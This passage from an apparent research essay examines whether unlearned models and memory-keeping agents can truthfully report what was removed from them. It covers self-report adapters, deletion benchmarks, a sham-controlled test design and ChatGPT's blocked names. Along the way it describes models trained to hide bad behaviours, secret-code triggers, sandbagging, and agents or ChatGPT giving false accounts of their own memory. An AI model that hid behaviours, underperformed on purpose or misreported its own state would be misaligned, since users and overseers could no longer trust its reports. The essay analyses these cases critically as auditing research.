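The best evidence against this critique is the mechanism in Gemma, which researchers had already described when the critique appeared. If detection depended on a single internal direction that made the model say "Yes", an injection along that direction should trigger it and the opposite injection should not. In 23.3 percent of the pairs of easily detected concepts tested, injections in both directions triggered detection. Detection in Gemma is therefore more complex than a simple push towards "Yes". However,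 the features that suppress the default "No" respond to many kinds of disturbance, as would also be expected of a general detector of oddness. Singh and colleagues cite this work as a first step towards the evidence they want.

A general detector of oddness would still be useful for finding damage in a model, but less useful for learning about the model's history, because a subject the model never learned may also seem odd. If a retrained model and an unlearned model both report that something is wrong when Keltvedt comes up, their reports can't show which model once knew about her.

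### Reports about lasting changes to the weights

The changes in these experiments last only as long as the researcher keeps applying them. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) studied changes that training had stored in the models' weights. The researchers trained Qwen models to make choices for 100 fictional characters, for example choosing washing machines for Gregor Samsa. Each character had random preference weights for five features, such as noise and price. The training data contained the choices but never stated the preference weights. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to state them.

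The 32-billion-parameter model learned to choose well long before it could describe its choices accurately. Early in training, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its descriptions correlated at only about 0.25 with its own choices. Later, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to describe anything. The smaller Qwen models also learned to choose well but never became good at describing their choices.

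Atkinson and colleagues then measured which parts of the new weights mattered for choosing and which mattered for describing. The two patterns had an average similarity of 0.34 in models that gave accurate descriptions, compared with 0.08 in the others. A tester could use this measure to look for reports that depend on what they describe, without needing to understand the reports.

So a large model can learn to report something in its weights without being trained to describe itself. But unlearning usually involves a short period of training, and accurate descriptions appeared late in training here. The training here also added preferences, while successful unlearning removes the knowledge the model would have to describe.

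### Training a model to describe its own weight update

Other researchers train models to describe changes directly. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, do this with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer can attach to a model. They make many altered copies $M_i$ of one model, each with a known change, and train a single adapter $A$ to minimise

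$$L(A) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_{M_i\oplus A}(y_i\,|\,q_i)$$

Here $M_i\oplus A$ is the altered copy with the adapter attached, $q_i$ is a question such as "What topic were you trained on?", and $y_i$ is the right answer. The altered copies stay fixed. The method is called Diff Interpretation Tuning.

In the main test, each copy had a hidden habit of bringing up a favourite topic, such as basketball, when a prompt began with a secret code. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on another 100. Without the code, its descriptions of the hidden topics scored 4.76 out of 5, compared with 1.21 for the answers the copies gave when asked directly. A second adapter learned to recover the headline behind a set of news stories that a copy had trained on. An adapter trained for one of these tasks did not work for the other. Every training example in the main test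 had a hidden topic to report, so the adapter had no practice in answering that nothing had changed.

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to a model with 70 billion weights and a much wider range of behaviours. A second stage of training aimed to reduce invented reports. The adapter described models it hadn't trained on, and another model rated each description's accuracy from 1 to 10. Further training then favoured descriptions that scored at least 7 over those that scored at least two points lower.

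They tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden bad behaviours and were trained not to confess them. An automated investigator found the behaviour 59 percent of the time with the adapter and 53 percent of the time with the next-best tool. The investigator had ten guesses for each model, so this doesn't mean that 59 percent of the adapter's statements were true.

The closest tested case to a removed ability is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. With the adapter attached, two sandbagging models described something like sandbagging in 33.0 percent of their replies, compared with 15.8 percent for models that didn't sandbag. If a tester starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that a model is sandbagging, one such reply raises that to only about 68 percent. The descriptions also didn't match how the two models sandbagged. A sandbagging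 model still has the ability, so sandbagging is closer to suppression than to removal.

Shenoy and colleagues usually train the adapter on the original model and then attach it to altered copies. Someone who downloads an unlearned model may not have the original and would then have to train the adapter on a model that already contains the change. In a test of this situation with two hidden behaviours, the adapter reported the behaviour 8 to 10 percent of the time, compared with 22 to 26 percent when the change came after the adapter's training.

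Unlearning can make a model's self-reports false without the developer intending it, so a reader that detects side effects would be especially useful. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, collected 213 models that other people had adapted for various purposes and measured how their safety had changed. Another model rated each reply to a harmful request from 1 to 5, with higher scores for more harmful help. For each category of request $c$, the change was

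$$\Delta e_{i,c} = e_c(M_i) - e_c(M_0)$$

where $e_c$ is the average rating, $M_i$ the adapted model and $M_0$ its original. If the average for requests about cyberattacks rose from 2.0 to 3.2, the adapter had to learn to report that the model had become riskier. It also had to learn to report changes in the other direction, so some of its training examples described a loss of harmful behaviour.

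The adapter receives the original weights' output and the change in that output separately, while earlier adapters received only the layer's input. On average, it did better than a standard adapter on new models and new safety categories. However, its answers are about how a model responds to requests, and a model can refuse more often without having forgotten anything.

In *Imprint Reader*, Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) criticise the two earlier adapter methods for inventing descriptions when a weight update carries no information. They train a complete copy of Qwen3-14B as the reader. In each training step, they temporarily add a weight update to the reader, ask a general question about what has changed, without any clue about the content, and correct the reader's answer. Of every 64 updates, 24 contain new facts, 24 new behaviours, 8 are empty and 8 are random noise. For the empty and random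 updates, the right answer is that nothing new is present.

The reader did poorly on new updates. In 100 attempts at each, it produced at least one correct description for 2 percent of the updates with facts and 16 percent of those with behaviours. It was better at recognising correct descriptions, since it assigned them a higher probability when given the matching update than when given another of the same type. The difference was about 13 percent per token.

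The reader soon learned to give the standard answer for empty and random updates, but these may be easy to recognise. Real training produces structured updates, and a reader could learn to report new content whenever it detects structure. A stricter control would use an update from real training that had no lasting effect on what the model knows.

### Why an absence may be harder to describe

None of these four studies set out to test a reader on unlearned models. Almost all of the changes they describe add something, which the altered model can then express. For example, a copy with a hidden interest in basketball will talk about basketball when given the right code. An unlearned model can't easily produce examples of what it lacks. To report that someone removed material about Keltvedt, it would have to distinguish her from the countless people it never knew anything about.

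A model could notice or describe the removal of a person from its training only if some trace of her remained, for example if it still recognized her name. Better removal would leave less of a trace. With exact unlearning, as with forging, no one could tell from the weights which training history had produced them.

An auditor who still has the original model could get around the problem by reversing the comparison. The weight update from the original to the unlearned model removes Keltvedt, so the opposite update adds her. The auditor could train a reader on the unlearned model and then add the opposite update, which is the kind of change these methods can sometimes describe. The reader might then answer that it had learned about a Norwegian crime novelist. Nobody seems likely to want this in a public product, because it would reveal whose information the developer had removed. The answer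 would also not be the unlearned model's own report, since the opposite update restores what the model had lost.

### A test with a sham treatment

None of the studies described here compares how unlearned models and suitable controls answer when asked whether anything was removed from them. Surgical trials suggest one way to design such a control. Patients may feel better because of the incision and the attention, so some trials give one group a sham operation, which includes everything except the step under test. A model may similarly react to extra training whether or not it lost anything, so the control could be a model given similar training that removes nothing.

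The test needs three groups of copies of one model. The researcher chooses ten subjects that the model knows well and that developers rarely remove, such as beekeeping or the history of tea. Each copy in the first group unlearns one of these subjects, chosen at random so that the model can't infer the answer from what it has read about unlearning. The second group gets the sham, which is the same procedure for the same number of steps, but with a forget set that describes an invented subject the model never learned. The third group gets no further training.

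The researcher should then confirm that each removal worked, ideally with Deeb and Roger's method of retraining on some of the removed facts and testing the others. If the knowledge is still in the weights, a copy's report that it was removed is false. The researcher should also check that the sham procedure didn't damage knowledge the sham copies were meant to keep. The sham and real weight updates should be similar in size.

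Each copy then gets the question in a new conversation, before anyone mentions the ten subjects. Otherwise, a copy might write nonsense about beekeeping and infer from it that the subject had been removed. The table gives three invented sets of results, as the percentage of copies in each group that report a removal.

| Unlearned | Sham | Untouched | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | No usable report |
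| 40 | 38 | 5 | The copies notice further training, but not removal |
| 40 | 10 | 5 | The reports depend at least partly on the loss |

The next question is which of the ten subjects the developer removed. With 40 unlearned copies, guessing would give about four correct answers, and ten or more would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time. The number of copies matters more than the number of replies, because a thousand replies from one copy may all reflect the same chance effect of its training. The sham and untouched copies should get this question too, because the model may favor one answer, such as "beekeeping", regardless of what was removed.

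If every copy says that nothing has been removed, the researcher could repeat the test with Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' document in every prompt, or with an adapter trained on other removals. The researcher could also train an outside classifier to distinguish unlearned copies from sham ones, and test it on held-out copies of both kinds. If the classifier succeeds, the copies contain information about the removal that doesn't appear in their answers, and better training or prompting might get them to report it. If several well-designed classifiers all fail, there is probably little for the model to report.

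## Deletion outside the weights: agent memory and released products

A language model can only infer what its training contained, but an agent has better evidence about its past. The software around the model keeps records of what the agent read and did, and the model reads them before it answers. An agent that booked a hotel on Monday can say so on Friday because the booking is in its records. Deleting that record can therefore change what the agent says it did without changing the model's weights.

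### The places where a booking can remain

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a hotel in Tromsø, and the agent does so. The user then changes her mind, has the agent cancel the booking, and asks it to delete everything about it. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, describe the layers in which such information can persist:

- The conversation contains the user's request, the agent's call to the booking site and the confirmation that came back.
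- Summaries replace older parts of a long conversation. The model writes them itself, perhaps as "hotel arranged for the Norway trip".
- Plans list what the agent still intends to do, such as sending a check-in reminder.
- The memory store holds notes that the agent keeps between sessions.
- Cached computation (the key-value cache) holds the numbers the model worked out while reading the earlier text, which the system stores to avoid repeating the work.

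According to Yao and colleagues, the delete function in current agents typically removes only the note in the memory store. The summary in this example doesn't mention Tromsø, so a search for the city's name would miss it too.

### Deleting the record during a session

To measure what survives, the researchers adapted 280 scripted sessions from three test suites. In each session, an item such as a home address reached the agent through its memory or a tool's reply, and the agent used it in at least one answer. The researchers then applied a forgetting method and gave the agent a task that could draw on the item, such as arranging an appointment near the user's home. They counted a leak if the item appeared in the answer, in an instruction to a tool or in a new memory note.

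The table shows the share of Llama-3.1-8B sessions with a leak. For the last column, the researchers asked about the item in six ways in 30 sessions from each suite, and counted a leak if any of the six answers revealed it.

| Method | LongMemEval | ToolSandbox | AgentDojo | Any of six questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Memory record deleted | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.97 | – |
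| Agent told to forget | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Source deleted, summaries and plans kept | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.39 | 0.73–0.97 |
| Selective replay | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Deleting the memory record made no difference. The design made this almost certain, because the deletion left the current session intact and the test task came in that same session. The result fairly demonstrates that a delete button doesn't make an agent lose the information while it is still working. It doesn't show how much would leak in a new session, where the agent would depend on its stored notes.

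Telling the agent to forget seemed to work better, especially on AgentDojo, but the tasks there never required the item. When the researchers simply asked the agent what it had been told to forget, it revealed the item in 87 to 100 percent of sessions. If such an agent said "I don't know your address", that would be false, because the address would still be in the text it was reading.

An agent can also act on deleted information without mentioning it. In another test, a user had ruled out one of two similar providers and then withdrawn that preference. Agents that had never seen the preference chose the other provider 32 percent of the time. After the memory record was deleted, the agent chose that provider every time and never cited the preference. It didn't cite the preference when nothing had been deleted either, so its silence isn't a sign of forgetting. Yao and colleagues don't report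 asking these agents to explain their choice, but an agent that answered "no particular reason" would have been wrong about its own behaviour.

### An agent that never saw the item

The study's standard for success is a twin agent that went through the same session without the item. Write $R_t$ for everything the agent holds after step $t$, $o_t$ for what it reads at that step, and $F$ for the process that turns one state into the next. The forget target $z$ first appears at step $\tau$, and the session has $T$ steps. Then

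$$R_t = F(R_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad U(R_T, z) = R_T^{-z}$$

The first equation describes the session. The second requires the forgetting operation $U$ to turn the agent's final state into $R_T^{-z}$, the final state of the twin. This is the retrained-model standard applied to a session instead of a training run, and meeting it takes much less computation. The agent and its twin are identical until the item appears, so the system can return to step $\tau - 1$ and rerun the rest without it. That takes $T - \tau + 1$ steps, or ten if the hotel request came at step 31 of 40.

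Yao and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no exact method that can only read stored states or run the agent forward can use fewer steps. Their selective replay works this way, using a record of which items each summary and plan came from. It recomputed 133 tokens on average, compared with 1,235 for restarting the session. With the same random choices, its output matched the restarted agent's token for token in all 450 trials.

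When only the item's own entries were removed from the cache, the agent still leaked the item in 93 percent of ToolSandbox sessions, because the model had computed the neighbouring entries while reading the item. Removing the entries also disturbed the agent's choice of tools more than leaving everything in place did.

### "Did you ever book a hotel for me?"

Suppose the replay succeeds and the user later asks this question. The agent could give any of three answers.

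| Answer | Is it true of the agent? | Would the twin say it? |
|---|---|---|
| "No" | No | Yes |
| "I have no record of one" | Yes, if the deletion reached every layer | Yes |
| "A record was deleted" | Yes | No |

The twin standard accepts "no" and "I have no record" in the proportion the twin would give them. It penalises "a record was deleted", because nobody deleted anything from the twin. Of these three answers, only "I have no record" is both true and accepted.

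An agent's false denial about its own past is a more serious error than an ordinary model's. A model that denies having read about an obscure novelist is plainly guessing. An agent normally has a full log of its actions, so users have good reason to take its "no" as a report of what the log contains. After a deletion, the log is missing the entries the user is asking about.

The guarantee also doesn't cover a hotel booking, because Yao and colleagues' proof assumes that the agent has caused no lasting effects in the outside world after the item appeared. The hotel may have sent a confirmation email or charged a cancellation fee. The real agent might find both if it can read the user's inbox, but the twin would find neither. If the hotel charged a fee, the agent's "no" would contradict the user's bank statement. Nor does the guarantee cover later messages that the user would have written differently.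 If she wrote "make it two nights" after the booking, the replay could keep that message, which makes sense only if there was a booking.

The agent could give a fuller answer, such as "I have no record of a booking, but some of my records have been deleted". It would need a deletion log that records when a deletion happened but not what was removed. This answer wouldn't add to the study's leak count, because it doesn't reveal the item, but it would count as a difference in the comparison with the twin.

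For actions that affect money or other people, we think the fuller answer is better, since the user may need to dispute a charge. The argument is weaker if several people share the agent. Someone who asked it to delete the record of a surprise trip would not want it to tell her partner that a record is missing. A reasonable arrangement would give the deletion log to the person who requested the deletion and have the agent tell everyone else only that it has no record.

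### What happens when a user asks an agent to forget

In Yao and colleagues' tests, the software was given the item to remove. Users normally make the request in a sentence, and the memory system has to act on it. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this called BEMULA, which has 50 invented conversations spread over many sessions, with 135 requests to forget something. Some requests concern one fact, while others cover a whole category, a period of time or a conclusion that follows from other facts.

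Each conversation has a control version with small talk in place of the requests. This prevents a system from earning credit for forgetting a fact it never stored. After the conversation, the researchers ask about the target in a new session. Unless the user replaced an old fact with a new one, an answer counts as correct only if it reports the information as unavailable and doesn't reveal it. The researchers also test whether the system kept other facts, can learn similar ones, and reveals the target in response to five kinds of trick question.

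Xie and colleagues tested six memory systems, each with two or three language models, and also tried putting the whole conversation in the prompt. The table shows some of the results in percent, where GPT means GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek means DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

| System | Stored the target | Forgot on request | Kept other facts | Resisted tricks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation, DeepSeek | 75.0 | 53.6 | 46.0 | 32.9 |
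| LangMem, DeepSeek | 92.0 | 40.6 | 74.0 | 35.7 |
| LangMem, GPT | 50.4 | 37.9 | 20.0 | 25.6 |
| SimpleMem, GPT | 93.3 | 16.1 | 82.7 | 18.7 |
| Mem0, GPT | 89.7 | 8.5 | 80.0 | 4.7 |

No system fully satisfied more than two of the 135 requests (1.5 percent). This measure is very strict because one wrong answer to any related question fails the request. A system also gets credit for resisting a trick question only if the same trick worked on the control version, so a system that never falls for a trick gets no credit for it. The middle columns give a fairer measure, but the results there are still poor.

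Most of these systems have no way to carry out a request to forget. The simplest one stores every message, including the request itself. One request in the benchmark asks the agent to forget a routine physical examination in December 2024, so storing that request records the fact again. LangMem can delete notes during a conversation, but with GPT it also deleted facts it had not been asked to remove, including the user's street address.

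A model can also score well by making a false report about itself. When the whole conversation is in the prompt, nothing has been deleted, so a model that says the fact is unavailable is denying something it can read. Apart from the replacement requests, every success in that row is a denial of this kind. DeepSeek also failed 81 questions about facts it should have kept, and on 66 of them it claimed not to have the information. LangMem's denials are more likely to be true because it can remove notes.

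The conversations themselves contain a second false report. After each request, the scripted assistant confirms that the information is gone. The researchers wrote these confirmations into the benchmark, so they aren't evidence of what the systems would have said. But an assistant that gave such confirmations while using one of these memory systems would usually be wrong about what it had just done.

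### Do agents with unlearned weights invent answers?

An agent's weights can also hold the deleted information. In *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) present AUBench, which adds a memory store and an offline search tool to TOFU's 200 invented authors. They unlearned ten of these authors from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, using NPO and two forms of gradient ascent with a retain term, then questioned the models alone, with memory, with search, and with both.

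In the caption to their overview diagram, Lin and colleagues write that unlearning replaces the target fact with "a fabricated answer rather than a refusal". Their main measure can't establish this. It counts the words that the model's answer shares with the reference answer:

$$F1 = \frac{2\,|T_{pred} \cap T_{ref}|}{|T_{pred}| + |T_{ref}|}$$

Here $T_{pred}$ and $T_{ref}$ are the words of the two answers. Suppose the reference is "Oriane Keltvedt was born in Tromsø, Norway". The score for three possible replies would be:

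| Reply | F1 |
|---|---|
| "Oriane Keltvedt was born in Bergen, Norway" | 0.86 |
| "I don't know where she was born" | 0.27 |
| "Tromsø" | 0.25 |

The fabrication scores far above the refusal, and the correct one-word answer scores lowest. A fall in the average could therefore come from refusals, gibberish, different wording or invented facts. For Qwen, unlearning with a KL retain term lowered the average on forgotten authors from 43.6 to 16.8 percent. The average on authors the model should have remembered also fell, from 43.4 to 19.1 percent, so general damage accounts for much of the drop on forgotten authors.

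Lin and colleagues counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "no information", but they report the counts only for agents with the search tool. The Llama agents never refused and almost never returned an empty reply. Their low scores fit the claim about fabrication, though poorly worded or garbled answers would produce the same pattern. One Qwen agent with search gave empty replies, which are neither fabrications nor refusals, to 58 percent of the questions about forgotten authors.

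With both memory and search, two of the three Qwen agents refused 9.5 and 7.5 percent of questions about forgotten authors, but at most 0.3 percent of those about retained authors. These agents did sometimes admit a gap, mostly when asked about forgotten authors.

The most direct support for the caption is a single printed example, in which the reference answer traces an author's style to a lawyer father and a zoologist mother. After NPO, Qwen without memory or tools credited a childhood split between town and country. With search, it described a different author's childhood in Harare, and with both memory and search, it described the right author's childhood but placed it in Bangkok. All three answers are fabrications, but the paper doesn't print the original model's answer to the same question. Separate tests of unlearned models without tools also found invented answers, so the caption's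 claim may well be right, but AUBench adds little evidence for it.

The paper is also unclear about whether the agent could look the facts up. According to the caption, the memory store and search index had no record of the forgotten authors, but the discussion of the results attributes higher scores to memory restoring the deleted knowledge. With memory available, Qwen correctly described the author's mother as a zoologist. If the memory store didn't contain this fact, it was still in the weights. Either way, the model's answer without memory did not reliably show what the whole agent could say.

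### The names ChatGPT would not write

Public evidence about deletion in released products is mostly anecdotal. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped with an error when it was about to write certain names. Willison (2024) lists six: David Mayer, Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. ChatGPT replied "I'm unable to produce a response" and the chat ended. 404 Media reported that the error appeared even when a user asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left.

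The block was not a case of unlearning. Willison notes that it affected only the consumer apps, while the programming interface (API), through which developers send requests to OpenAI's models, worked normally. The reversed name also suggests that the model could still work out "David Mayer" and that something outside it stopped the reply. The error message was accurate about the app but would have been false as a description of the model's ability.

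OpenAI gave a partial explanation, calling the block on David Mayer a glitch and saying that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. Mind Matters reports that OpenAI also said ChatGPT may withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. The company removed the block on Mayer's name within days, but the other five names still produced the error.

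The reason for the other blocks is less certain. Hood, an Australian mayor, had complained about false claims that ChatGPT made about him, and Turley, a law professor, had accused it of inventing a scandal. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* described the journalist Benj Edwards's account of the filter as speculation. In a comment on the article, Edwards traced the filter to a settlement with Hood in April 2023 and wrote that OpenAI had not disputed his reporting.

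After the fix, a reporter asked ChatGPT why it had been unable to write "David Mayer". According to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*, ChatGPT suggested "privacy concerns, data biases, and incomplete datasets", along with a possible problem in its filters, and added that OpenAI's updates fill such gaps and improve its comprehension. The mentions of privacy and filters agree with what OpenAI said, but nothing the company said supports the explanations about biased or incomplete data, which wrongly suggest that the model had not known the name.

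ChatGPT probably had no access to the block list or to any record of the change, so it gave the usual reasons a chatbot might fail. Users could not tell which were right. The same would presumably happen if a developer unlearned the name from the weights.

OpenAI does alter its models' weights for privacy, but through refusal training. Its listed privacy measures include training models to reject requests for private or sensitive personal information, even if the information is available online.

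None of the studies or company statements discussed here includes a developer's test of what an unlearned production model says about itself. Such a test would be hard for outsiders to run. They were able to locate the ChatGPT block because the API gave them access to the model without the filter. To test unlearned weights, they would need the original model for comparison, which usually only the developer has.
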